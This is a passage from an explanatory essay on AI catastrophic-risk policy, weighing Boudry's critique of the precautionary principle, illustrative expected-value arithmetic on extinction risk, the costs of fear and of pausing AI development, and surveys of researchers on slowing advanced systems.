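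Boudry attacks a stronger version of the principle, under which people should avoid a new technology if anyone can describe a catastrophe it might cause. He thinks this version is biased towards whatever already exists, because it covers the harm a technology might do but not the harm of going without it. It may even be incoherent, because going without AI could also end in catastrophe, for example if a pandemic struck that AI could have helped to stop. The principle would then forbid both building AI and not building it.

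Boudry's examples are technologies that people feared too much. He argues that opposition to nuclear energy led to billions of tons of avoidable emissions and tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, to avoid radiation at about the level of the natural background. During the COVID pandemic, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots. COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine, so in Boudry's view the suspensions led to deaths.

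These are strong examples against the strict version of the principle, but they are less useful as a guide to AI. Scientists could measure the radiation and count the clots, so regulators who looked at the figures could see that the feared harm was smaller than the harm of doing without. No such figures exist for advanced AI. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas regulators can lift a mistaken vaccine suspension, although the suspension does terrible harm to the people who fall ill in the meantime.

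Boudry accepts much of this. He does not claim that the dangers of AI are as exaggerated as those of nuclear power. He also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a longtime critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for risks that are terrible and irreversible. Boudry writes that if the experts who expect such a catastrophe are right, even the promise of immortality would not justify the risk.

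Invented numbers show why irreversible catastrophes may need a rule of their own. Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 100 if all goes well and a loss of 10,000 if it ends in catastrophe. With a probability p of catastrophe, its expected value is

100 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p,

which is positive only if p is below about 1%. At LeCun's 0.01%, the technology is worth about 99. At the surveyed researchers' 10%, it is worth −910. The ordinary method of weighing costs against benefits gives opposite answers depending on the one number that nobody knows. In that situation, it seems reasonable to give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome, provided that this doesn't cost too much.

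Someone still has to decide which catastrophes are credible, or Sunstein's principle becomes as strict as the one it replaces. Boudry doubts that machine-learning researchers are the right judges, because he thinks they tend to project human nature onto machines. He wants to include psychologists and biologists, who have studied what it means for something to have goals. His request for wider expertise is fair, but it does not clearly favour his side, since Müller and Szathmáry are biologists.

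### What fear costs, and what delay costs

New Humanist warns that fear can itself do lasting harm. Frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, sometimes in response to a threat that later fades. New laws should therefore follow public debate and be limited in scope, open to challenge and reversible. The European Union's AI Act meets most of these conditions but has no firm expiry dates that would force lawmakers to reconsider it. The British and American governments set up their AI safety institutes without legislation. This matters little while the institutes only give advice, but it would matter more if they gained real powers.

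Fear can also speed up the race to build a superintelligence. New Humanist describes a pattern in which AI leaders trust their own company to build one safely but expect disaster if a rival gets there first, which gives them a reason to hurry. Elon Musk warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, and now says people can trust his company with the same technology.

Another cost is the loss of whatever good AI would have done. Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the alarm, now calls superintelligence "the big unlock" on the way to any really great future. He expects it could cure diseases and speed up the move to clean energy. Suppose, for illustration, that such an AI would save a million lives a year. A one-year pause would then cost a million lives. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would save as many in expectation if it lowered the chance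 of human extinction by

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125%,

or one-eightieth of a percentage point. Anyone who takes a 10% risk of extinction seriously will find that a very low bar.

The calculation shows how much is at stake, but it assumes that a pause would reduce the risk. A pause achieves little unless researchers use the time to make the next systems safer. The risk could also rise if one company paused and a less careful competitor took the lead, which is why Amodei wants companies and governments to slow down together. According to SMARTmania, Altman agreed with him, but Irving found the proposal inadequate, arguing that companies overestimate how much they depend on one another's cooperation and could simply stop.

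AI researchers are divided about whether to slow AI development. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost four in ten wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half would slow or stop them. The Cybernews sample is too small and too different from AI Impacts' to show that opinion has shifted, though it may well have after the events of the summer.

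Some precautions are worth taking before this disagreement is settled, because they impose little burden and governments can reverse them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) accepts that much remains uncertain, and asks policymakers first to find out how far companies have automated their own research. That would not slow anyone down much and would give governments better evidence for deciding whether the benefits of a pause outweigh its drawbacks.
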